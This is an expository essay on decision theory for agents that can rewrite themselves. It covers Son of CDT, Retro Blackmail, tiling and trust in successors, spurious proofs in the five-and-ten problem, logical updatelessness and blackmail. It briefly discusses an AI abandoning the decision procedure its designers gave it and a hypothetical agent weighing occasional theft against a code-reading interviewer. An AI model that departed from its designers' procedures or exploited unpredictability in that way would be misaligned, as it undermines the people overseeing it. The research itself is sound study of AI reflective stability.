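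Yudkowsky claims only that the agent prefers *some* other procedure to CDT, since it might like a third procedure better than CDT with an exception. He knew of no formal method for comparing whole procedures, so he argues from particular problems. He grants that an agent that valued causal reasoning above any sum of money would keep CDT, but only because its utility function places value on doing so.

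### Son of CDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, worked out what a CDT agent would choose if it could write any program at all. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday looks for the code f with the highest value of

Σ P(o | m, do(code = f)) × U(o),

where m is everything it knows on Monday. The new agent keeps to this standard permanently, whereas a CDT agent works out causal effects afresh each time it chooses. People who work on these theories call the new agent *Son of CDT*.

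Suppose the agent can rewrite its code on Monday and will play Newcomb's problem twice on Wednesday, with two different predictors. One examined it on Sunday, and the other will examine it on Tuesday. Each is right 99% of the time about what the new code will do, since even Sunday's predictor could foresee the rewrite. On Monday, the agent can still affect Tuesday's forecast but not Sunday's. It expects to take both boxes in the game with Sunday's predictor, so it gives the closed box in that game a 1% chance of being full, whatever code it considers.

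| Against Sunday's predictor | Against Tuesday's predictor | Value by CDT on Monday | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | One box | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $21,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent writes code that takes both boxes against Sunday's predictor and one box against Tuesday's. It earns $979,000 less on average than an agent that takes one box each time, but it calculates that taking both boxes against Sunday's predictor gains it $1,000.

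Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a similar example and extends it to copies. Son of CDT cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made after the rewrite but defects against one made before it, even if the earlier copy has since rewritten itself in the same way and the two now run identical code.

The date matters only because it usually shows what the rewrite could have influenced. If a predictor makes its prediction on Tuesday from a backup of the program saved on Sunday, Son of CDT takes both boxes. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents it creates will treat the same original moment as special. Son of CDT judges each later rewrite by Monday's standard, so it has no reason to change that moment. It is therefore reflectively consistent in problems like these, even though CDT is not.

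### Would a CDT agent imitate TDT?

In the abstract of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky claims that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on "a large class of problems". The longer abstract specifies that the choice is between imitating TDT and staying as they are. The table supports this claim for CDT. If both predictors work by running the agent's computation, a TDT agent takes one box each time, so the CDT agent values imitating TDT at $1,000,000 and staying with CDT at only $22,000. But if it expected to meet only Sunday's predictor, it would value TDT at $10,000 and CDT at $11,000, so it would stay with CDT.

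If the agent can choose any code, it prefers Son of CDT to TDT. The difference is only $1,000 in the two-predictor case but can be larger in other cases. Suppose a perfect predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday and then play counterfactual mugging with it. On Monday, code that pays after losing the toss has an expected value of $4,950. Son of CDT therefore pays, as a UDT agent does, while a TDT agent refuses.

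Son of CDT also differs from a UDT agent. Like UDT 1.1, it compares whole policies, but it starts from what its parent knew on Monday and counts only the physical effects of the new code. If its parent had already lost the toss on Sunday and knew it, Son of CDT would refuse the mugger. It would also refuse if the toss were still to come but the predictor's forecast depended only on Sunday's code.

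Soares and Fallenstein use a case called *Retro Blackmail* to show that ignoring early predictions can be expensive. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows this and can rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

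If the AI were going to make itself refuse to pay, the researcher could foresee this from the original code and wouldn't release the virus. But the forecast depends on a copy of that code that a CDT agent can no longer influence, so the agent treats the forecast as fixed, and refusing seems only to increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. An agent that was certain the virus was coming would even pay up to $50 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. Rewriting itself earlier wouldn't help, because once the agent starts running, it can't causally influence a forecast made from its original program.

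### What an EDT agent would become

On Monday, an EDT agent considers what it would learn from writing each program. Sunday's predictor foresaw the rewrite, so writing a program that takes one box is evidence that Sunday's closed box is full. The agent therefore evaluates the four programs by the last column of the table and writes a program that takes one box both times.

Whether an EDT agent would rewrite its decision procedure depends on what it already knows. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld contrasts this with CDT in counterfactual mugging. A CDT agent would bind itself to pay only if the predictor's model came from a future version of the agent. Oesterheld and many critics of CDT would bind themselves as long as they didn't know how the coin had landed, even if the predictor had modeled a past version of them.

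The claim about imitating TDT holds for EDT in several cases. Before Newcomb's Soda, an EDT agent would switch to TDT to eat vanilla and gain $1,000. It would also switch before meeting Parfit's driver, if TDT agents pay as Yudkowsky intended. But if it expected a counterfactual mugging, it would want to become an agent that pays, whereas a TDT agent would refuse to pay.

The chewing-gum problem is harder for the claim, because people have the gene from birth. Suppose people who write themselves a program that chews gum have the gene as often as other chewers do. An EDT agent would then regard writing such a program as bad news. It would put its risk of death at 80.9% if it imitated TDT, which chews gum, and 19.8% if it wrote a program that avoided gum. The tickle defense might remove this correlation, but then the agent would have chewed gum without rewriting itself. XOR blackmail raises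 a similar difficulty. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before any letter arrives will make itself refuse to pay, but one that already has the letter will write code that pays. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT and CDT are unstable for similar reasons.

### The creator's lookup table

A UDT 1.1 agent has nothing to gain from code that follows another policy, just as it has no use for a binding device. In the discussion of the 2009 proposal, Dai also considered a separate algorithm to which a creator would never need to add exceptions, and asked how it was related to the timeless and updateless ones. When an AI running this algorithm receives an input, it works out what its creator would have entered for that input in a complete lookup table, and returns that entry. The hypothetical creator has unlimited time and computing power, and so can list the best output for every input the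 AI might receive. The AI pays in counterfactual mugging, since a creator writing the table before the toss would enter "pay".

The kind of AI an agent would build depends on how that agent makes decisions. Dai conjectured that a TDT creator would produce an AI equivalent to a TDT agent, while a CDT creator would produce one that was reflectively consistent and took one box in Newcomb's problem, but defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The part about TDT doesn't fit the theory as Yudkowsky later described it. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT creator deciding before the coin toss would build an AI that pays, but a TDT agent that has already lost the toss refuses to pay.

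Another problem arises when the creator and the AI have different beliefs. Suppose a predictor began a counterfactual mugging before the creator started writing the AI, and only the AI finds out. A CDT creator would program the AI to refuse because the prediction had already been made, while a UDT creator would program it to pay. Dai answered that the creator should build its own decision theory, prior, utility function and memories into the AI, which would then use them to choose.

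This doesn't settle whose memories to use when there are several creators. Suppose agent A builds agent B before the toss, and B builds agent C after learning that the toss was lost. A's table has C pay the mugger, but a table based on B's memories may have C refuse. The same question arises within a single agent, which in effect creates its own later states. If each state wrote a new table from its current beliefs, the agent would end up updating. UDT avoids this by always using the original beliefs, so an agent that starts with bad beliefs can be stuck with them.

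In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for a way to limit the damage. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, but the agent first watches several practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, a UDT 1.1 agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent pays regardless of what the practice tosses showed. So UDT can use later information freely when no predictor's response depends on how the agent would have acted without that information. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for uncertainty about mathematics, where an agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, but they don't yet know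 how to achieve this.

### When an agent approves of its successors

In *Understanding Trust*, an agent *trusts* a later self if, given some set of possible modifications, it doesn't prefer to modify that self. A property *tiles* if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it over time, so it repeats like a pattern of tiles. The idea goes back to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about agents that act on proofs. A theorem of logic makes it difficult for such agents to trust themselves, but it isn't an obstacle for the agents that Demski and colleagues study, which use probabilities.

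UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on outward behavior, an assumption called Policy Fairness. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. For example, instead of soldering its circuits, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as if it had. Under Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good.

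Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they require that the agent be able to trust its successor without such a prediction. *Embedded Agency* treats the case of a more intelligent successor as a harder version of the tiling problem and points out that, to an agent, its future self is just another part of the environment.

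UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it is a better test. It sometimes has good reason to modify itself, since becoming UDT 1.1 would help with the numbered copies. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions looks at least as good too. Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this is close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, which the agent was supposed to work out.

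A third theorem has the agent reason about its decision procedure. It makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and can't trigger further modifications.
- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that its separate choices will fit together well.
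- It knows that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though not what it will choose.
- It expects a later choice made by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best option.

The proof compares forcing a particular later response with leaving the choice to the agent's later self. A forced response can't be better than the best one available, and the agent expects its later self to do at least as well as that best response. So the agent has no reason to force one.

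The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and describe all the proofs as sketches. A later paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of modifications that always work. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, every action in that paper's model has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

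These theorems describe agents that can evaluate a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines whether any procedure guaranteed to finish can do this, and relates the question to Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. An agent might therefore approve of better successors in principle but be unable to recognise one.

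### Why this mattered for AI

An AI system that can modify itself may not keep the decision procedure its designers gave it. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares predicted that a sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon stop using it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the initial choice still matters, because even a system able to correct its designers' mistakes judges each correction by the standard it already has. A CDT agent fixes the problems it recognizes and becomes Son of CDT, which still pays the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail.

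Most predictions made before the rewrite may soon stop mattering, but anyone who kept the original code could create a new problem of this kind years later. This is less of a concern for a system whose early code nobody else has.

*Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling research, also lists among its aims preserving safety-relevant properties through self-modification and understanding when people can justifiably trust AI systems. An AI that trusted people's decisions in the same sense would not want to interfere with those decisions.

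### Does wanting to change show a mistake?

A causal decision theorist can accept all the calculations about CDT and deny that they count against it. James Joyce, who defends CDT, imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits to a one-boxer, Irene, that she would have been better off as Irene's type. Arbital quotes Joyce as saying that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Similarly, a CDT agent can rewrite itself before a prediction because it wants a full box, without thinking that leaving $1,000 behind is a good way to choose once the box is full.

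Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He would think less of an agent that refused to adopt a silly decision procedure when someone threatened to wipe out humanity unless it did. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only in fair problems, and a causal decision theorist can dispute whether Newcomb's problem is fair.

Arbital replies that CDT needs one theory of rational choice and another of the procedure a rational agent would force on its future self. An account on which agents want to keep their current decision procedure would need only one theory. But simplicity and stability aren't enough to justify a decision theory. The rule "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" is simple, and Arbital notes that it also recommends itself, since "alphabetical decision theory" comes before "causal decision theory". Son of CDT is also stable, but it loses $979,000 on average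 against Sunday's predictor.

I think the objection shows that an agent's willingness to change its procedure doesn't prove it chose irrationally. But the objection does much less to reassure someone building a machine that can edit itself. If the machine would replace CDT at the first opportunity, a defense of CDT doesn't help the builder predict how the machine will behave afterwards.

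## When the choice refers to itself: proofs and predictions about one's own output

An agent that can read its own source code may be able to work out what it will do. This causes trouble for TDT, UDT and FDT, which compare possible outputs of the agent's computation by what would happen if it returned each one. A deterministic computation returns only one output, so supposing that it returns any other contradicts a mathematical fact. Such a supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to evaluate one.

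### Why an agent must consider outputs it never returns

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can work out what every sequence of presses would do. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so her choice is a fact about that world. If she will take a $10 bill instead of a $5 bill, a complete description of her world implies that she takes the $10. The description rules out taking the $5, so she can't treat it as another input to try. But to choose the $10 because it is worth more, she has to evaluate taking the $5 somehow.

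Conditional probabilities don't help if she already knows what she will do. If the agent is certain not to perform a, then P(a) = 0 and

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = 0/0.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks terrible even if the right path is better.

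Logic allows equally useless inferences. An agent may know that it maximises its winnings and that one option is worth $10. If it then supposes that it takes the $5 bill instead, it can infer that the bill is worth at least $10.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent chooses between the two bills and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, A, and the program of its universe, U. Lightly rewritten from *Embedded Agency*, they are

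```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    # for a long time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
    #   "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    # where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if found_proof_with_x_greater_than_y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent receives whichever amount it takes, $5 or $10. If it searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that favors the $5 and to take the $10 by default.

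The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems of arithmetic strong enough to prove statements about their own proofs. According to an essay in the review Inference, whenever such a system proves "if S is provable, then S" for a sentence S, it also proves S. If the system's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so "if S is provable, then S" holds for every S. Surprisingly, the system can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

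Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and it is false that the agent takes the $10.
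5. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this conclusion.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(The agent's search is finite, so strictly speaking the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. That version holds when the limit is large enough.)

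*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*, although it contains no error. Taking the $10 would have made S false, but the proof leads the agent to take the $5, so S is true. The system can also prove, from the universe's code, that taking the $10 pays $10. The two results are consistent. Together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid and the agent never sees what it would have gotten by taking the $10.

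The example is slightly rigged, as *Embedded Agency* admits, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. An agent that searched short proofs first and acted on whatever it learned about the two bills would take the $10, since the non-spurious proofs are very easy here. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If a long, convoluted program that provably did the same thing replaced U, the shortest proof could be spurious.

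People don't make this mistake. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might predict something absurd about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because the $5 really is worse. *Embedded Agency* raises the problem because people evidently do something right here that we don't know how to formalize, not to warn that intelligent machines will start choosing the smaller bill.

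### Acting against any proof about one's own choice

One remedy is for the agent, before comparing its options, to look for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option. A comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this the *chicken rule*.

If the agent finds a proof that it won't take the $10, the rule makes it take the $10. The formal system can verify this by tracing the program, so it proves both that the agent takes the $10 and that it doesn't. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof for the agent to find. This also rules out the spurious proof of S, because S and the universe's code together imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's search for proofs about itself only has to run a little longer than its search for proofs about payoffs.

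The rule stops the agent from ruling out an option in advance, but the agent can still prove absurd things about that option. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays $5 for every option except option 1. Option 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and nothing if it isn't. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so option 1 should be worth $10.

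Consider an agent that takes option 1 only if it finds a proof in PA that it won't (the chicken rule) or a proof that option 1 pays $10. PA can reason about this agent as follows:

- If the agent takes option 1 because of the chicken rule, PA proves both that it does and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
- If it takes option 1 because of a proof that option 1 pays $10, PA also proves that it takes option 1, and hence that it gets $10. In this universe, that amounts to a proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

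Either way, PA is inconsistent if the agent takes option 1, so PA proves that option 1 pays nothing, and the agent takes the $5 instead. It has treated its own choice as evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as the other agent treated going right as evidence of a cosmic ray. Troll Bridge, which counts against evidential versions of UDT, works similarly. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that such a provable result isn't a real consequence of the choice.

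An agent that learns from experience can use a looser version of the chicken rule, in which it takes a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. By playing similar games many times, it learns what each action leads to, but only in cases where it acts unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* imagines such an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. An occasional random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But if the agent concluded from this that it should steal, the interviewer would foresee that and not hire it.

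### Competing accounts of logical counterfactuals

Dai would have the agent condition on the statement that its source code returns a given output. This requires the agent to be uncertain about its output, but standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its code would already know its action. Even if the theory is relaxed to allow this uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein expect conditioning on logical facts to bring back many of the problems of EDT, because whatever would make the agent return an unlikely output may also affect other things.

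FDT instead removes the arrows that lead into the node for the output, but it needs a diagram that nobody knows a general method for drawing. Soares and Fallenstein add that an opponent's program might be written in another language or made deliberately obscure, which would make even a copy hard to recognize.

Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is *the kind of agent who chooses a*. This is true of some agents and false of others, but never contradictory. It avoids the mathematics, but the agent then needs to know what else would be true of it if it were that kind of agent. People who would take one box may differ from the agent in many ways unrelated to the predictor's forecast.

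A third approach, Soares and Fallenstein's *proof-based UDT*, relies on proofs. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies and returns the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome if returned. In Retro Blackmail, where a researcher holds a copy of the AI's original code, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. No proof connects paying with an outcome of 0. But PA can prove that refusing leads to 0, because the copy that the researcher reasons about also refuses, so the virus never arrives. The AI therefore refuses. The algorithm needs no diagram, because the proof search identifies its copies.

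Searching from the best outcome down also provides something like the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent never returns some policy, it could prove anything about what follows from returning it, including the best outcome, so the algorithm could return that policy and contradict the proof. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists. This protection is lost when the algorithm evaluates a different program. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. PA proves that the program never returns Medium, so it also proves that returning Medium would yield 3, and the algorithm may name Medium as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

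The algorithm also has to determine whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, and it is of little use when the outcome depends on chance.

The forum post that proposed linking facts through shared proofs also considers deriving the arrows of a causal diagram from probabilities. A causal diagram implies that some variables are independent once one knows certain others, and such patterns can reveal the direction of an arrow. Take two digits of pi that an agent hasn't computed, and let C be the statement that both are even. At first, the agent can't learn anything about one digit's parity from the other's. But if it learns that C is false and that one digit is even, it can infer that the other is odd. This pattern fits arrows from the digits to C, not from C to the digits.

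One difficulty is that an agent that has computed both digits assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1, so the pattern vanishes. To recover it, the agent would have to forget what it knows or return to its earlier beliefs, and the post has no firm proposal for how. Another difficulty is that different diagrams can fit the same probabilities. The post's conjecture is that realistic diagrams contain so many variables that some third fact will usually settle an arrow's direction.

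Even with a perfect causal diagram, an agent must still choose whether to intervene or to condition on its action. Suppose that early in life an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although the diagram has no arrow from burning money to death. An agent that conditions burns the $10, while one that intervenes keeps the money, which together with the proof implies that it will die soon.

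### An agent that can compute the forecast

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, in which the agent can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing, unlike in the problems so far. The predictor knows only that the agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It doesn't simulate the agent in detail.

If the agent runs the simulation before it chooses, it becomes certain of the forecast and stays certain whatever it supposes about its own output. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever the simulation shows, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out from its general knowledge of the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that the predictor knew couldn't run the simulation could have received the $1 million.

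This resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 because it ignores what it sees when it compares policies. But the result of a calculation changes the mathematical intuition that the agent uses to evaluate every policy, and isn't part of the agent's input. So a UDT agent updates on mathematics even though it doesn't update on anything it sees.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* presents a formal version by Vladimir Slepnev in which one player uses PA and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true. In the first case, the predictor searches for PA proofs of what the agent will do, and the agent uses ZFC. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

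In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap axioms. The agent can now follow the predictor's calculation to the end, but it can't prove that ZFC is reliable. The predictor reasons that if the box is full, the agent will confirm this in PA, prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and take both. If the box is empty, the agent will confirm that too and take both for $1,000. Since the agent takes both either way, the predictor leaves the box empty. A commenter on the post suggests that an agent with no reason to trust the predictor's axioms may be right to take both boxes. That seems fair for the second case, but Drescher's version doesn't depend on distrust.

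Another objection is that the prediction is effectively fixed at "two boxes", since nothing the agent does in the game affects it. This is partly a dispute about whether the problem is fair. If the game repeated and the predictor learned from past choices, a learning agent would discover that taking only one box eventually leads the predictor to fill it, but it would not discover this if the predictor only analysed the agent's code.

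Extra predictive power can also hurt an agent when both players have something to gain. In another of Slepnev's examples, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the total is at most 10. The human, knowing only that the agent is an excellent predictor, writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

### Choosing when to stop thinking

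An agent might prove that any decision based on a long calculation will bring only $1,000. The proof is useless unless the agent's decision theory lets it skip the calculation or ignore the answer. In January 2011, Dai proposed a version of UDT that allows this, and later reposted the proposal in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

The starting point was a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has far more time to think. The agent with more time is likely to simulate the other completely while working out the consequences of its options. It then knows the other's move and defects. Dai thought that each agent should instead turn itself into a program K, which simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit.

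A *UDT2* agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it, rather than choosing an action or a policy. At regular intervals, it interrupts its mathematical reasoning and considers what would follow if it became each possible program at that moment. It can also choose to keep thinking and decide later. If the numbered copies expect their decisions to be positively correlated, they can solve their problem by both becoming the program "choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise".

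Dai wrote that UDT2 also seems to solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem, but skipped the details. Presumably the agent would stop before running the simulation because it judges that the box will be full if it takes one box immediately and empty if it keeps thinking. To do this, the agent must judge the consequences of further thought accurately after very little thought. The predictor must also be able to tell that the agent will stop in time. Dai never worked out a precise version and was "not very happy with it" when reposting the idea.

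Two puzzles that Dai wrote in 2010 show why UDT2 considers more than the final output. In one, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and puts $1 million in the closed box only if the simulation has chosen to take only that box by then. The real agent has 10^200 steps, but loses the million if it takes more than 10^100 to decide. In the other, the agent picks one of a million boxes, and every box contains $1 million except the one the predictor expects it to pick, so it matters how hard the agent's reasoning is to predict. Neither problem is *decision-determined*, because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on what it decides.

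### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

UDT agents pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging because they still give weight to the branch in which they won the toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid if the digit were even.

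Before calculating the digit, an agent that thinks both parities equally likely expects a policy of paying to be worth $4,950, as it would with a coin. Once it has calculated that the digit is 8, an odd digit has probability zero and paying is worth −$100. To pay at this point, the agent has to ignore the calculation when it chooses its policy, just as UDT ignores an observation, and this is called *logical updatelessness*. The agent still uses the result to identify which part of the policy applies, but it chooses the policy by giving weight to an odd digit, which it now knows to be impossible.

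It is also harder to define what the predictor forecasts. With a coin, the predictor can run the agent's program on the input "you lost" and see what happens. But suppose the digit is really 5, and the predictor wants to know what the agent would do if it were even. An agent that can calculate the digit would notice that it isn't. Nesov's solution is to operate on the agent's code. If the agent's rule is

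```
if is_even(pi(n)):
    give(100)
```

the predictor replaces `is_even(pi(n))` with `True` and runs the result. The modified program hands over the $100, so the predictor awards the $10,000.

One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if an odd digit were even, and that the result depends on the details of the predictor's program. The agent's knowledge of the digit might not appear as a separate expression that the predictor can replace. The reader also asked what would happen if the mugging depended on whether the number 1 is even. Nesov accepted that this change would be much harder to make, because far more of the agent's knowledge depends on 1 being odd, but he saw no difference in principle.

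Dai reached the same answer another way. An agent that computes the digit as even can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent is a copy that the predictor modified. It should therefore act as if it doesn't know the digit's parity, and pay. This treats the problem as uncertainty about which program is running, so the agent doesn't have to imagine different mathematics. But it works only if the predictor makes its forecast by altering the agent's code and running it.

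### How much mathematics to ignore

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that an agent has to be logically updateless if it wants to avoid needing commitments. In its example, an AI that lacks the resources to calculate the millionth digit of pi must write a successor that has them. The successor will face the mugging, and the first AI will receive the winnings. The first AI only has to specify whether the successor pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If it considers the two equally likely, it should accept. So it writes a successor that still pays after proving that the digit is even, and a single agent would have to do the same to be reflectively consistent.

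The conclusion is uncomfortable because the successor may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. In the extreme case, an agent with a fixed *logical prior* would keep making sacrifices for the sake of cases in which 2 + 2 = 5. One reply is that an agent would never have committed to this, because it would already have known that 2 + 2 = 4 when it made the commitment. This reply limits what the agent has to ignore, but it makes the answer depend on which moment counts as the beginning.

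The moment the agent goes back to can reverse its decision. If p was the agent's probability at that moment that the digit was odd, paying is better when $10,000 × p is greater than $100 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above about 0.0099. An agent that goes back to before it did any calculation puts p at 0.5 and pays. If a rough calculation had reduced p to 0.005, an agent that goes back only that far refuses. Going back further makes the agent more consistent with its earliest self, but that self knew less mathematics and may have had foolish probabilities.

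The same question arises in bargaining. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) considers parties with different goals who want to build an AI together. They could fix the weight of each goal now, let the AI set the weights after it has worked out more of the relevant mathematics, or bargain as if they knew less than they do. A deal that seems fair in ignorance may turn out to strongly favor one party. However, a party that already knows the mathematics is in its favor has no selfish reason to bargain as if it didn't know.

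*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to construct a suitable prior. The method assigns every complete theory, including inconsistent ones, a "quality" equal to the probability that the theory passes a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. This lets an agent grade false statements, but the method has problems when the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

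### What logical inductors provide

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which offered better tools for handling the uncertainty itself. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has done more mathematics can always make money from someone who has done less. Logical induction therefore requires only that such sets of bets be hard to find, given limits on how complicated the bookmaker's strategy is and how much computation it takes. According to Demski and colleagues, agents that meet this standard have many desirable properties, including some that concern reasoning about themselves.

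But logical induction doesn't provide a good logical prior, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that were enough to define a version of UDT for such agents, though Demski and colleagues describe it as not a very good one.

Their 2025 paper also gives a general condition under which an updateless agent can use what it has learned, as it did with the practice tosses in counterfactual mugging. Let φ be the statement that the agent responds to its present observation in a certain way. For any set of mutually exclusive observations o that covers every possibility,

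E(U | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(U | φ, o).

If φ has almost no effect on the probability of any observation or on expected utility in the branches the agent isn't in, the agent can behave as if it had updated. A logically updateless agent with this property would use everything it had calculated unless it saw a good reason not to. Bad early beliefs would then do less harm, although the agent would still rely on its early beliefs to judge when such a reason exists.

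One obstacle to building such an agent is that it is unclear what counts as a mathematical observation. Someone who thinks for an hour may change many beliefs without learning any single new fact. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible belief state. But at any moment a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is much too long to be among those sentences.

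Sam Eisenstat's *Bayesian logical induction* addresses this by placing extra conditions on beliefs about very long sentences, so that each change in belief again looks like ordinary updating on an observation. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what follows from its own possible responses. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help. The agent's estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and its confidence in a general statement should carry over to every instance, however long the sentence stating it. They haven't proved that these conditions are enough.

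## Committing when others can commit too

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a blackmailer or business rival has a stake in what the agent chooses, and can adapt to the agent's policy or commit to a policy of their own. Updateless agents do well against opponents who only adapt, but have much more trouble with opponents who also commit.

### Threats made only to people who would pay

Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret and demands $100 for keeping quiet. Publishing it would cost the target $1,000. Preparing the threat costs the blackmailer $10 and publishing costs another $20, but the blackmailer always publishes if the target refuses.

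| | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, target pays | $90 | −$100 |
| Threat, target refuses | −$30 | −$1,000 |

The blackmailer forecasts what each target would do if threatened, is right 99% of the time, and threatens only those who seem likely to pay.

A CDT agent that receives the threat can't cause the blackmailer not to have made it, so it pays $100 to save $1,000. An EDT agent also pays, because it already knows about the threat. A UDT agent compares policies using its beliefs from before the forecast:

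- Pay: 0.99 × (−$100) = −$99
- Refuse: 0.01 × (−$1,000) = −$10

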